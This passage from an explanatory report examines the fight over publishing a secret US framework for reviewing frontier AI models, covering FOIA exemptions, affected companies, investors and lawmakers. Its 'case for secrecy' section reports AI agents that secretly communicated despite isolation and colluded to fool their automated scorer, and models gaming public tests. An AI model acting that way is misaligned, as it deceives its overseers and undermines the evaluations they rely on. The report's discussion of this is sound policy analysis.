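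The deliberative process privilege would not justify withholding separable facts or settled rules, and the attorney-client privilege would cover only confidential legal advice. Of the three privileges, only the presidential communications privilege could easily cover all seven pages, so the government's Exemption 5 claim for the whole framework depends heavily on it. That privilege is hard to claim for a text that agencies developed for use with companies.

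Parts of the partner messages may also be releasable. A list with every name blacked out could still show how many partners the government cleared, and any standard conditions in the emails might show what those partners had to accept. The government would have to explain why even that information is confidential.

### The arguments for each kind of record

| Record | Exemptions claimed | Strongest point for withholding | Strongest point for release |
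|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-page framework | 1, 3 and 5 | Its security procedures could help a foreign spy, and judges usually defer to officials on such risks. | It appears to be a finished policy that officials discussed with companies, and much of it probably contains no security details. |
| 28 messages about trusted partners | 1, 3 and 4 | The names come from the labs' private customer lists and could help hackers choose targets. | The decision to clear a partner is the government's own, and the risk to security falls once a model is public. |
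| Draft executive order | 5 | It contains legal advice about a decision the president had not yet made. | The government offers it as the record of its legal authority, so it may have adopted some of the reasoning. |

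## Who is affected by the secrecy, and the case for and against it

The exemptions determine what the government may withhold from people who request records, but the president can still publish the framework, declassifying it first if necessary. Many of the businesses and advocacy groups that want him to publish it accept that the government should review powerful AI models, but they object to depending on rules they can't read. The best reasons for secrecy apply much more to the tests and the partners' names than to the steps of the review.

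### A software company that lost its models

Arthur Rothrock is a California litigator who runs Legion LegalTech, a small company whose AI software drafts court documents for lawyers. He learned of the June 12 directive against Anthropic's models when Claude Fable 5 stopped working. Two of his engineers were using it to write software, and he had four large projects under way himself. In the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), an unpaid witness statement for Protect Democracy, he wrote that nobody had warned Legion.

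Legion went 18 days without its best development model. It had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5, so its customers kept their service. If it had, lawyers facing court deadlines would have lost the software they were using.

Legion tunes its software to each model's behavior, and switching models sets development back by weeks. Since June, Rothrock has had to consider moving engineers from product development to building backups that use other vendors' models or run models on Legion's own hardware. He doesn't know whether the government is likely enough to suspend another model without warning to justify the expense, or whether the framework restricts access by nationality, as the June directive did. Apart from him, all of Legion's software developers are in Canada. Allied governments outside the process are also guessing, according to Axios.

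Rothrock also complains that he can't find out whether Legion's rivals are among the roughly 100 organizations that reportedly get early access to covered models, or how to apply. A rival that got a model two weeks early could finish much of its engineering before Legion received the model. The risk may be small for Legion, because early access is meant to strengthen cybersecurity and legal software companies are not an obvious choice. The terms of access may also forbid other uses.

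Even if the framework were published, Rothrock might not learn when BIS would use export controls again, which is his most urgent question. The June suspension relied on those controls, and the executive order left them in place, but the framework covers voluntary review and might not address their use. He could still learn whether reviewers can block a model and whether its customers would get any notice.

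### Legion's own lawsuit

Legion sued ten weeks before Protect Democracy did. It filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive, and Rothrock states that it also moved for a preliminary injunction.

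The government withdrew the directive a week later. Legion got its access back and dropped the case, so no judge decided whether BIS had the power to shut off the models. The lawsuit may have added some pressure, but it didn't necessarily cause the withdrawal, since Anthropic and the government had also agreed on new safeguards.

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" is an advocate's description. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said publicly that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

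Rothrock also sent several FOIA requests about the export limits in mid-June and asked the agencies to expedite them. The first agency to answer took 58 days to refuse to expedite, although the law allows 10 days for that decision. Some agencies had not replied by the end of August.

### Investors who can't read the rules

Tom Chavez is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco studio that starts and funds AI companies. In the *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026), he compared the framework with the privacy laws that Europe and the United States introduced while he was running data companies. Those laws were demanding, but he could read them and design products to comply. Some of the companies he co-founded existed because a published rule had created a problem they could solve. He wrote that in more than 25 years he had never had to invest in an industry whose main federal rules outsiders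 couldn't read.

Griff Bohm is a partner at Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that measure AI safety and check that AI systems comply with regulations. Protect Democracy's brief quotes him as saying that "submitting models for review prior to release is a good idea". He asks only that the government publish the framework, so that private companies can build products that support it. Without the text, a startup has to guess what the reviewers want and could lose a development cycle if it guesses wrong. Bohm argues that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule only if they can find out what it requires.

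Both investors would benefit commercially if the framework were published. Chavez somewhat overstates the problem. When he signed his statement, his firm was about to finance two AI companies and start a third, so the secrecy had not stopped him from investing. Investors also regularly bet on what future laws will require.

The framework differs from a future law because some people in the market already know what it says. Suppose two investors are bidding for a startup that helps developers prepare for the review. If one of them sits on the board of a company that officials briefed, that investor may know whether the startup's product is useful, while the other has to guess.

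The framework might disappoint Bohm, though. A startup that tests models for safety would most want to see the government's own tests and threshold, and Protect Democracy has not asked for those. The framework would be more useful to a company that sells secure storage or systems for logging who uses a model.

### Whether secrecy favors the largest companies

Chavez's most important argument is that a secret system "structurally favors incumbents over new entrants", because startups have no government-relations staff and no seat at private meetings. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) also describes the secrecy as an advantage for big companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their discussions.

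The companies that took part can prepare for a review earlier, and some had a chance to change the draft. But they don't all want the same rules. Techdirt quotes a New York Times report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions. Such restrictions could have secured the two companies' lead. Several of the other four make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use them, and their executives privately built a case for open models.

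The reported exclusion of open models is consistent with what those executives wanted. Such lobbying is normal and doesn't show corruption, but smaller companies can't tell how much it influenced the final text.

Many small developers lose little directly, because their models are not advanced enough for the review. A company that releases open models may even gain, since it doesn't have to consider a month's wait. Businesses such as Legion that build on the leading models lose more, as do security companies whose competitors may be trusted partners. Secrecy can also weaken the review if companies don't volunteer because they know little about it.

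### The letter from left and right

Twenty-eight organizations wrote to President Trump on September 9 to ask him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The signers included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. A fair-housing group and an association of voice actors also signed.

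In its letter, ARI asks for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", and accepts that officials might have to withhold some portions. It doesn't ask for the names of participating companies or trusted partners, so in that respect its request would be easier to grant than Protect Democracy's. But "standards" could include the threshold for a covered model, which Protect Democracy left out of its request.

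The groups argue that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers its own AI rules. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to govern it. They write that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier compared the review to bank regulation. It argued that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation, and that customers need to know their bank meets strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the review's standards, although banks must obey their rules, while AI developers can officially decline a review.

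As of early December, there was no published reply to the groups, only the October refusal of Protect Democracy's request.

### What members of Congress have asked for

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 4, the day officials briefed companies on the framework. The signers were Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The senators asked when and how the administration restricts the use of advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

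Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Gillibrand is a member. Officials could have answered them in a classified briefing, so the need to keep secrets from the public doesn't explain why the two senators had to ask in an open letter.

The senators wanted a law as well as an explanation. In the letter, posted by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), they urged the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework". A law would do more than publishing the current framework would, because officials can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever they like. Congress could set the criteria in law and require regular reports on how officials apply them.

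Fortune (2026) reported that the senators also claimed the lack of clear rules was pushing American businesses toward Chinese AI. Unclear rules may contribute, but Chinese models are also cheaper, which could explain much of the shift.

A federal law did not seem close in the fall. Trump still opposed one at the end of September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

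### The case for secrecy

Secret tests are harder to cheat. Suppose the government treated a model as covered if it could break into at least 60 of 100 test networks. If Alder, the imaginary developer, knew this, it could adjust its model to break into only 59 and release it without a review, even though the model would be almost as dangerous. If the tests were public, a foreign government could also study them to learn which kinds of attack American officials weren't checking for.

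AI models might also exploit published tests. Protect Democracy's brief cites METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, which investigated July's attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked out a way to communicate with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. Some worked together on ways to fool the automated system scoring them. The lawyers cited this to argue for openness, but it is also a good reason to keep the tests themselves off the internet, where future models could learn from them.

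The partners' names are sensitive because attackers could use them to choose targets. A criminal with a list of 100 partners could look for the one with the weakest security, perhaps a small utility or a community bank, and break in there instead of at the company that made the model.

Keeping the framework private also makes it easier to change. AI models improve so quickly that officials may need to revise their methods every few months, and publishing each version could start a new round of lobbying. Developers might also tell the government more about a model's weaknesses if they trusted officials to keep that information confidential. This matters in a voluntary program, because companies that dislike the terms can leave.

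The danger is serious enough to justify some of these precautions. Gizmodo described growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A review that developers or attackers could easily get around would do little to prevent such misuse.

### Which reasons cover the procedures

These reasons don't apply equally to everything the government is withholding. In the table, "procedures" means the steps of the review, such as how a developer applies, who decides, and how officials choose partners.

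| Reason for secrecy | Tests and threshold | Partners' names | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers or foreign governments could get around the review | Strong | Weak | Weak, unless the text reveals what reviewers don't check |
| Attackers could steal a model | Weak | Strong before the model's release | Strong for storage and access controls, weak for the rest |
| Companies might share less information | Strong for one model's results, weak for a general threshold | Moderate, because the names reveal customers | Weak, because general rules don't expose a company's data |
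| The rules keep changing | Moderate | Weak | Weak, because officials can publish a dated version and revise it |

Knowing which office makes the decision wouldn't help a developer beat a hacking test. The executive order already made part of the procedure public, including the 30-day limit and the early-access stage for partners.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the criteria for choosing partners, because a hostile group could set up a company that appeared to meet them. But officials could publish the general criteria and still investigate each applicant privately, much as an employer can advertise a job's requirements without revealing how it checks references.

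Publishing the procedures would also help outsiders find mistakes. Deana El-Mallawany, the Protect Democracy lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy invites not only corruption but also errors that more openness could prevent. For example, if the published framework let Alder retrain a model after its review and release the new version unchecked, an outside researcher would probably notice.

Even some of the tests could be public. According to Protect Democracy's brief, Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Commerce Department's AI testing center, argued in an August essay for public, standardized testing tools because the benefit of trusted and independent standards outweighs the risk of disclosure. Officials could publish some tests and keep others secret to catch developers who had trained their models to pass the public ones. Gizmodo noted that the center has already worked with companies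 on pre-release tests while sharing information about models' capabilities with the public.

### What the administration was willing to publish

At the end of September, the administration made some AI safety terms public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting with Trump. According to Duball, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and to give their safety staff enough power to prevent unauthorized hacking. The commitment also calls for outside audits and for an independent board-level committee to review reports on each company's controls.

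The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

The commitment covers what companies promise to do, while the framework covers what the government does with their models. Rothrock could not learn from the commitment whether he could lose another model overnight, and a security company could not learn from it how to become a trusted partner. The commitment also doesn't show that officials could safely name the partners, because its six signers are famous companies that attackers already know about.

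It does weaken the argument that officials must keep general safety standards or the names of participating developers secret. Outsiders can also use the published terms to check on the companies. If one of the six never sets up its board committee, a reporter or shareholder can point to the promise and ask why, but nobody outside the review can check compliance with the framework this way.
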